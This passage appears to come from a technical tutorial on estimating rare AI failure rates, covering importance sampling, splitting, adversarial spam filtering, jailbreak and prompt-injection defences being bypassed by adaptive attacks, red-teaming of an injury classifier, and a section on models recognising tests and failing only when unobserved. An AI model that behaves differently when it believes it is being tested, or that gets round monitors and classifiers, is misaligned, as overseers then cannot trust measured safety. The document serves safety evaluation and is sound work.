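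Forecast error comes partly from noise in the highest test scores, which usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. This agrees with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high more often than too low. Error also comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if scores beyond the tested range rise faster than the fitted line, and too high if they level off.

The forecast will be too low if the test sample omits a kind of input that causes failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts don't help predict its behavior on the rare ones, fitting a better curve to those scores can't correct the forecast.

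Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and applied it to 2,050 others from the same random split. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large. They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 test sets had larger underestimates.

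One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, the method repeatedly splits the training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and trains the model to reduce the error of the forecast from one to the other. It blocks any change that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training to reduce risk. In a simple grid world with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary training to raise the score.

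This can only work for failures that the training inputs include. A kind of prompt missing from both the test and training data has no effect on the training loss, so the forecast could still miss it.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each failing response y gets the weight

w(y) = P(y) / Q(y)

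where P(y) is its probability under the original model and Q(y) its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of responses drawn, including the safe ones. An enriched test set uses the same correction for its cases. Here a developer can calculate the weights exactly, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

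Suppose the original model fails once in a million responses, and the failures consist of two equally likely texts, A and B. The altered model fails half the time, again with A and B equally likely, so each failure has a weight of 0.000002. About 500 of 1,000 responses from the altered model will be failures, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion responses for the same relative error.

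The method is unreliable if the altered model almost never produces one type of failure. Suppose the original model produces failures A and B equally often, but the altered model produces A half the time and B only once in a billion. A sample of 1,000 will include about 500 copies of A, each with a weight of one in a million, and the estimate will be half the true rate. The sample gives no sign of the error, because all the weights are equal. About one such sample in a million will include B, with a weight of 500, and the estimated failure rate will be 50%. The method is correct on average only because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

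Long responses make the weights harder to control. If the alteration's effect on probability differs by just 5% per token between two 200-token responses, their weights differ by a factor of about 17,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to make a chosen event more likely without moving it too far from the original. During training, they check whether a few responses carry most of the total weight and, if so, keep the model closer to the original. This check detects unstable weights among the sampled responses, but it can't detect a way of failing that never appears in the sample, as in the example with A and B.

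Tests of iterative unalignment used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. They covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training was counted. On GPT-2, an estimate from 128 responses was typically within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value in 95% of repeated runs.

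Using several altered distributions reduces the risk of missing some failures. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, put a weighted average of several distributions in the denominator of w(y), so a weight becomes very large only if all of them give the response far less probability than the original model does. They asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. To draw samples, they repeatedly cut a story off, generated a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result. Each sample revises the previous one, so the search can have trouble reaching failures that look very different. When Yang and colleagues compared this search with their own method, it found no examples of events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

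In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) combine importance sampling with extrapolation. They use the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning to construct a series of altered models in which the failure becomes steadily more common. They scan the series without labels and select a model in which the failure is frequent but its rate has not yet levelled off. They label responses only from that model, then estimate the original model's failure rate both by reweighting the failures and by extending the slope of the log failure rate back to the original. For example, if 10% of the selected model's responses fail and the slope implies a tenfold fall with each step back, the estimated rate for an original model four steps back is 1 in 100,000.

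In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. A response failed if it used an ordinary comparison, which a program could detect automatically. Across all tests, 37 of the 41 estimated rates were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled responses, whereas measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of responses.

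Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure took a single form. For longer code, the failures took several forms that the altered model didn't always produce, and reweighting sometimes missed the true rate by a lot. Extending the slope avoided these large misses, but it assumes the slope stays about the same throughout the extended range.

### Reaching a failure through intermediate levels

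Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. If every failure has to pass through levels 1 to K, then

failure rate = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(level K, given level K − 1)

In an ideal case there are six levels, each reached from the one before with a probability of 0.1, and the tester draws 1,000 independent samples for each level. About 100 of each 1,000 samples reach the level, so the relative variance per level is 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23%. These 6,000 samples estimate a rate of one in a million about as precisely as 18.5 million samples drawn directly.

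In practice, the samples at each level are usually not independent, because testers make them by copying and varying the ones that reached the previous level. Splitting also needs a score that shows which samples are getting closer to failure. If a failure happens without warning, splitting may discard the samples that would have led to it early on.

Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate the failure rate on a fixed prompt by splitting partial responses into weighted copies. They start several responses with equal weights and let the original model extend each by some tokens. They then use the model's internal activity, or a score for the text so far, to group the responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. For the next round, they give each group the same number of copies and keep its total weight unchanged. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished responses that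 are failures.

For example, suppose 100 partial responses have a weight of 0.01 each, and 95 look harmless while 5 look risky. After the split, each group has 50 copies that share its total weight equally (0.95 for the harmless group and 0.05 for the risky one), so each risky copy has a weight of 0.001. If two risky copies and no harmless ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.002.

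Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average whatever grouping the tester uses. With a poor grouping, individual estimates vary more, and many can be zero. They report that the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling for both small and large models in experiments on safety-related tasks, including one where a model writes toxic stories. Because every response comes from the original model, a tester can also change the definition of failure and reuse the responses.

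*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, draws random lists of numbers and converts each into a string of tokens using a second model's vocabulary. The tested model always picks the most probable next token, so only the prompt is random. At each level, RARETRAP keeps the prompts that led to the most severe responses and slightly changes the numbers behind them. It rejects any change that lowers the severity below the level already reached.

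Eshra and colleagues measured how often ten open-weight models produced extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extreme length. The method needs only a model's responses and could produce an estimate from as few as 200 of them. Such an estimate is rough, since even in the ideal case, two levels of 0.1 with 100 prompts each would estimate a probability of 1% with a relative error of 42%.

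The estimated probabilities varied substantially between models and between ways of constructing the prompts. Eshra and colleagues intend them for comparing models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in deployment. This restriction is necessary because users presumably send very few prompts that resemble strings of tokens derived from random numbers.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

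Ordinary error measures, such as squared error, work badly for these estimates. If the true rate is 1 in a million, squared error favours a method that never finds the failure and estimates zero over one that estimates 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high. Over a set of events, squared error also depends almost entirely on the most common ones.

Comparing logarithms solves the problem of scale, but the logarithm of zero is undefined. Squared error in logarithms is also not a proper scoring rule, because reporting their true expectation doesn't always give forecasters the best expected score. For example, if a forecaster thinks that rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ are equally likely, the expected rate is about 5 in a million, but an answer of 1 in a million minimizes the expected error.

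Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero. For a true rate p and an estimate e, the loss is

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates, and the two penalties are roughly equal at α = 1.5. To combine events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that being wrong by a factor of ten adds about the same loss however rare the event is. The table uses this weighting with ε set to a thousandth of the true rate, and its losses are comparable only within a row.

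| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 59 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 993 |

The choice of α can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu estimated the probability, over random prompts, that a particular token would be a small model's most probable next token. They compared their own splitting method, which works on the model's internal activity, with an older method that recombines parts of that activity as if they were independent. With similar penalties for over- and underestimates, splitting did better in models with one and four layers and about equally well in a model with two. With much larger penalties for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

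An upward bias can be useful in an audit for catastrophic failures, but its size is hard to know in advance. Adding an explicit safety margin to a more accurate estimate would be easier to justify.

Average errors also hide collapse. In the example with texts A and B, a researcher who repeated the estimate 1,000 times would almost certainly never get the 50% result, so the method would look stable. Yang and colleagues therefore report the error that 95% of repeated runs stay below. This shows how far off a typical bad run is, but not how large the errors are in the worst 5% of runs. Because it compares estimates with known rates, it would also show that the usual result is half the true value.

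### Checking estimates against counts

Researchers can check these methods only on events whose probability they can establish in some other way, usually by counting.

| Study | Source of chance | Models | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Prompts and responses | GPT-5 series | Rates in later use |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Mostly up to 90,000 other queries |
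| Reichherzer and colleagues | Responses | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Direct measurements, down to about 10⁻⁵ |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Events down to 10⁻⁹ |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts | Models with one to four layers | Events from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ |

The checks at 10⁻⁹ use small models and events that are easy to verify, such as the appearance of a token. A catastrophic failure of a large model might take many forms, and recognising it might need human judgment. Accurately estimating the probability of a rare token is therefore limited evidence that a method would work for such failures, even if they are equally rare.

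Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests. They think forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. But small differences in the assumed shape of the tail grow as the forecast extends further beyond the tests. The next table continues the invented example in which the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. All three curves fit both points exactly.

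| Queries | Log-normal | Line used by Jones and colleagues | Tenfold rise at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.007% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 1% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of two at 10,000 queries, which ordinary noise could easily hide, and by a factor of 23 at a million. A developer who checked the forecasts at 10,000 queries might have no good reason to prefer one curve, but would still have to choose one to forecast the risk at a million.

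Real use eventually provides some of the missing failure counts. Williams and colleagues repeat their measurements after release, and Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts as queries come in. A developer could stop or restrict a deployment if the risk from the riskiest queries rose faster than predicted. This monitoring gives no protection when the first sign of trouble is the severe failure itself. The forecasts also apply only while prompts keep coming from the same distribution, and an attacker can change that distribution.

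## When an adversary chooses the failure

An average failure rate describes what happens when cases arrive in some natural mix. An adversary, such as a fraudster probing a bank's monitor, picks the cases. Suppose an AI assistant receives four types of request:

| Type of request | Share of ordinary use | Failure rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
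| C | 9.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| D | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| All | 100% | | 0.18% |

Ordinary users run into a failure about once in 560 requests. An adversary who knows the table sends only type D requests and gets a failure 20% of the time. In ten independent tries, the adversary's chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 1.8% for ten ordinary requests.

Against this adversary, the worst class's failure rate is the right number to report. Picking the system with the lowest worst-class failure rate is a minimax choice, meaning it minimises the most an opponent can achieve. The average is a poor guide. Removing every type A failure would cut the average by 39% without affecting the adversary, while halving the type D rate would cut the average by only 6% but halve the adversary's chance on each try. To keep the chance of a failure in ten tries below 5%, the developer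 would have to reduce the type D failure rate to about 0.5%.

Even in this simple case, the adversary may care about more than the failure rate. If a type C failure is worth 100 times as much to the adversary as a type D failure, type C is the better target, because 0.005 × 100 is more than 0.2 × 1. A developer should then compare the classes by failure rate times the adversary's gain from a failure, minus what the adversary loses by trying.

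The calculation also relies on four unsafe assumptions: that the list of types is complete, that the failure rates stay the same once the adversary knows the defence, that the tries are independent, and that the system behaves the same in tests as in use.

### Failures missing from the list

If a fifth type of request that nobody has thought of fails 60% of the time, the adversary's chance of causing a failure is 60%, not the reported 20%. The methods for rare classes don't help with a class that has no examples. Balanced sampling has nothing to repeat, and SMOTE can only create new cases between existing ones. Pooling would predict that the new type fails about as often as similar known types, but an adversary hopes to find a type for which that prediction is wrong.

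For failures that occur in ordinary use, a tester can estimate what share of future failures will be of types not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this share is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures observed. If testers sort 1,000 failures and 12 types appear only once, about 1.2% of future failures should be of unseen types. This works only while failures keep coming from the same source, and an adversary who has found one of the unseen types can make every failure one of that type.

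Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two kinds of intrusion detector. Signature detectors look for patterns of known attacks, so they have difficulty with unknown ones and need frequent updates. Anomaly detectors flag activity that is unusual for a user or computer. They don't need a list of attacks, but an attacker may be able to gradually train them to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argue that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new.

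Unusual activity is also mostly harmless, so anomaly detectors tend to raise many false alarms. Axelsson's example is a site with a few dozen computers that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

### Prevalence under the adversary's control

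The correction for prevalence requires an attack rate, which the attackers decide. The next table keeps Axelsson's example, with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and varies only the attack rate.

| Intrusions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| Two a day | 67% |
| One a day | 50% |
| One every ten days | 9% |

A patient attacker therefore makes the alarms less believable to the person who has to act on them, without changing the detector. There were no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson drew on studies of people who supervise power stations, factories and ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false, and that the security officer at an ordinary site would probably ignore it. The recall that matters is the combined recall of the detector and the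 officer, which can fall to almost nothing while the detector's own recall stays at 100%.

### When the defence changes the cases

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the adversary can alter each spam message, but every change has a cost, and the adversary gives up on a message if disguising it would cost more than getting it through is worth. The classifier was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word and was then the standard method for spam. These are the results for a set of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, in the version where blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message:

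| | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary classifier, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware classifier, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

Recall fell from 80% to zero because the adversary changed the cases within the spam class. The prevalence of spam stayed at 17%, so no one could have predicted the fall by applying an importance weight to the class.

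The adversary-aware classifier works out which original messages the adversary would have turned into the one it has received. If A(x) is the altered form of message x, then

P(receiving x′, given spam) = sum of P(x, given spam) over every x with A(x) = x′

This also explains why it blocked no legitimate messages. Spam rarely arrives unaltered in this game, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably legitimate.

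A result of 93 is close to a best case, because the classifier knew the adversary's costs and strategy exactly, and the adversary didn't know that the classifier had changed. When the adversary could only make a narrower set of changes, the ordinary classifier missed 408 spam messages and the aware one missed 164. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the aware classifier did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the game never settled. Features that pointed to legitimate mail in one round pointed to spam in the next, because the adversary had used them in spam. The adversary then dropped them, and they began to point to legitimate mail again.

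Retraining on recent data is therefore only a partial solution, because methods for data that drift over time don't account for changes that depend on the classifier.

The same question arises for language models. Developers defend them against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules, and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, bypass defences of both kinds. A low failure rate on a fixed set of older attacks corresponds to the first row in the spam table.

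Forecasts of very rare failures have the same weakness. As Parulekar and Liu point out, an adversary's prompts can make a rare failure much more common. A model that fails on one in a million ordinary prompts can still fail every time on the prompt an adversary sends.

### Repeated tries

The figure of 89% for ten tries assumes that each try has a separate 20% chance. Whether this is right depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts within the class:

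| How the 20% arises | One random prompt, sent ten times | Ten different random prompts | The worst prompt, sent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails on 20% of tries | 89% | 89% | 20% |
| One prompt in five always fails | 20% | 89% | 100% |

A class's failure rate is an average over its prompts, so an adversary who can tell which prompts are more likely to fail may cause failures much more often than the worst-class score suggests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the fastest way to cause a failure is to repeat the case most likely to fail.

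Adversaries can also learn from failed tries. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 43%, compared with 10% if each try has a 1% chance. Adversaries can share what they learn too, as the agents did in AISI's hacking challenge when they reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

A developer can limit the number of tries, for example by suspending an account after three suspicious requests. At a failure rate of 20%, at least one of three tries will still succeed 49% of the time. An adversary with ten accounts has 30 tries and will almost certainly succeed, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open more accounts.

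Most safety benchmarks send each prompt once or a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared this with sending each prompt 100 times. The test used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, four models, and another language model as the grader. The randomness setting was zero, so a model should nearly always choose its most probable next token. The table gives the results for two of the models. The second row applies the benchmark's scoring rule to the published results of the longer test.

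| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, 3 responses per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| The same score, 100 responses per prompt | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Failure rate, all kinds | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Failure rate, harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% |

Broadwater concludes that short tests can hide large differences in reliability. But the number of responses per prompt can't explain most of the gap between the first two rows. Three responses per prompt give a noisier estimate of the average score than 100 do, but not a higher one. With 270 responses in total, the noise should be at most about 0.02, and the gap for Gemma is 0.10, so something else about the two tests must have differed.

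The definition of failure also matters a lot. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which is useless to someone who wants harmful instructions. Most of Gemma's were responses that didn't clearly refuse, which counted as failures even if they contained nothing harmful. The last row is probably the most relevant to an adversary.

Repeating prompts shows which ones can fail at all. A prompt that fails on 5% of tries has an 86% chance of passing all three tries in a short test, but less than a 1% chance of passing all 100 in a longer one. As expected, all four models had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. Broadwater treats the responses as independent and doesn't model adversaries, so the study measures what persistence can achieve without skill.

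### Automated search for failures in agents

Testers can search for the worst case before an adversary does. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did this for two simulated agents, one that drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and one that controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After training on 300,000 episodes (separate runs of the simulation), the humanoid agent typically failed once in 110,000. A tester who drew starting conditions at random would have needed more episodes than the agent was trained on to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

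A search needs some sign of which cases are dangerous, and an agent that almost never fails provides very few. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often, to train a network that predicts the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting condition x. The search then drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median over five agents in each setting.

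| | Episodes to first failure, random | Episodes to first failure, search | Typical improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Finding a failure within 33 episodes doesn't directly measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues estimated that rate by using the same predictor for importance sampling. They drew starting conditions with probability proportional to their ordinary probability times √f(x), then weighted each failure by its ordinary probability divided by its altered one. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repeated runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing. This 34-fold reduction is smaller than the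 3,100-fold reduction for finding a single failure because the estimate has to cover all the ways of failing.

The predictor also helped in choosing between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so a developer could only have chosen among those 36 at random. With the guided estimates, the developer could pick a version that was more than three times as reliable as a random choice would be on average.

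This search is a limited model of a real adversary because it only considers starting conditions that could occur in training and assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. A simpler search that replayed the conditions behind earlier failures found none in one of the five humanoid agents, although that agent could still fail. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing and protects against a misleading predictor.

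### People searching for failures in a text classifier

In language, software often can't verify that a failure is real, so people have to do the searching or at least check the results. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. They used injury to represent a catastrophic failure because people can recognise it easily.

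The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on ordinary examples, repeating the injurious ones up to five times to reduce the class imbalance. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which they collected examples that fooled the classifier and trained a new classifier on them. These adversarial examples came from contractors, from automatic paraphrases of what the contractors wrote, and from contractors using software that helped them search for more. Every classifier trained on the same total number of examples, so later ones didn't benefit from more data.

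On ordinary text, the four classifiers performed almost identically. Each missed two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations, a recall of about 99.9%. They used a very low threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations. At the natural prevalence of 2.4%, the baseline's precision was therefore about 9%. This mattered little because the language model could write another continuation, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

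The search told a different story. This is the average time that contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure, an improvement that could not be detected with 100,000 ordinary test cases. But the classifier is still far from safe. If failures turn up at a constant average rate, a contractor using the software has a 99% chance of finding one within an hour in the baseline classifier and a 90% chance in the final one.

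The failures did become milder. One researcher rated ten examples for each classifier without knowing which classifier each example had fooled, and those that fooled the later classifiers tended to involve less severe or less explicit injuries. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and depends on who was searching. When members of the research team searched, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

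Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the examples that had fooled the others. Later classifiers caught more of the examples aimed at earlier ones. The examples aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training had mostly left old weaknesses in place and had not created new ones. Each classifier missed every example collected against it, because contractors could submit only examples that fooled it. A test set built by attacking one system is therefore unfair to that system in any comparison.

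### When the system can recognise a test

The remaining assumption is that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. An ordinary classifier can't behave differently just because it is being tested, but an advanced language model might. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported evidence that models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. If recognising a test changes what a model does, the model is in effect the adversary, because whether a failure occurs depends on whether anyone is measuring it.

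Suppose a model fails on 5% of a certain kind of task in real use, but never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share s of the tests, then

measured failure rate = (1 − s) × 5%

With s at 99%, testers measure a rate of 0.05%, a hundredth of the true one. The rule for tests without failures also changes, from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − s)). After 300,000 trials without a failure, testers who ignore recognition would rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. With s at 99%, they can rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000, and if the model might recognise every test, they can't rule out any rate.

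Testers could correct for this if they knew s, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it. The error can also go the other way, since a model that mistakes a test for a harmless game might do things it would not do in real use. Making tests more like real use should help, for example by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. This is harder for a severe failure such as an attack on a power grid, because testers can't safely give a model a realistic opportunity to attack one.

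### What deliberate search can still establish

Testing can still put a lower bound on the worst case, whatever the adversary does next. Suppose a search finds a prompt that causes a severe failure, and the same prompt causes it again in 30 of 100 fresh tries. The exact 95% interval is 21–40%, so an adversary who finds this prompt can expect to succeed at least about a fifth of the time. A better search can only raise this bound, which requires no assumption about prevalence or about which classes are on the list.

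Finding no failures supports a much weaker conclusion. If people search for 100 hours and find nothing, a counterpart of the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that searchers like them would need more than about 33 hours on average to find a failure. But a more skilled group, or one that learns of a new kind of attack next month, could need far less time. Automated searches can also miss failures. The input searches that Parulekar and Liu discuss often find no prompt that triggers a very rare event, and then estimate its probability as zero.

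Fixed classes are also still useful for the more modest purpose of catching regressions. If a system failed on 20 of 1,000 known attacks last month and fails on 60 after an update, something has got worse, and the developer can find out what before anyone exploits it. Improvement on the same set is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained on those attacks or similar ones. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier did well on the examples that had fooled its predecessors, but contractors still found new failures in 26 minutes.

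### Reporting an adversarial test

A single failure rate can't describe a system under attack, because the rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. Ziegler and colleagues propose two measures: the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures, and how hard it is to find a new failure. The second measure is useful to readers only if it is reported along with what the searchers could do. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary had complete knowledge of the classifier, which few real spammers have, and Broadwater's test had no adversary.

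A report could, for example, give the following for an invented monitor:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Could read a description of the monitor but not see its scores |
| Attacker's budget | 50 tries per account, 20 accounts per person |
| Search effort | Ten specialists for 40 hours each |
| Failures found | 25, of which 6 came in the last 100 hours |
| Worst failure | Complete instructions for a serious fraud, repeated in 30 of 100 fresh tries |

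The specialists spent 400 hours, or 16 hours per failure. An adversary with costs, like the one in the spam game, will stop when success costs more than it brings in, so a reader can compare the 16 hours with what a failure is worth to an attacker. Sixteen hours of skilled work may deter someone who wants to send spam, but not someone who expects to steal a million dollars.

The specialists found about a quarter of the failures in the last quarter of the search, so they were still finding them at the same pace when they stopped, and there is probably a worse failure than any they recorded. If they had found none in the last 100 hours, that would have been some evidence that they were running out of ideas, though a different group might have had others.
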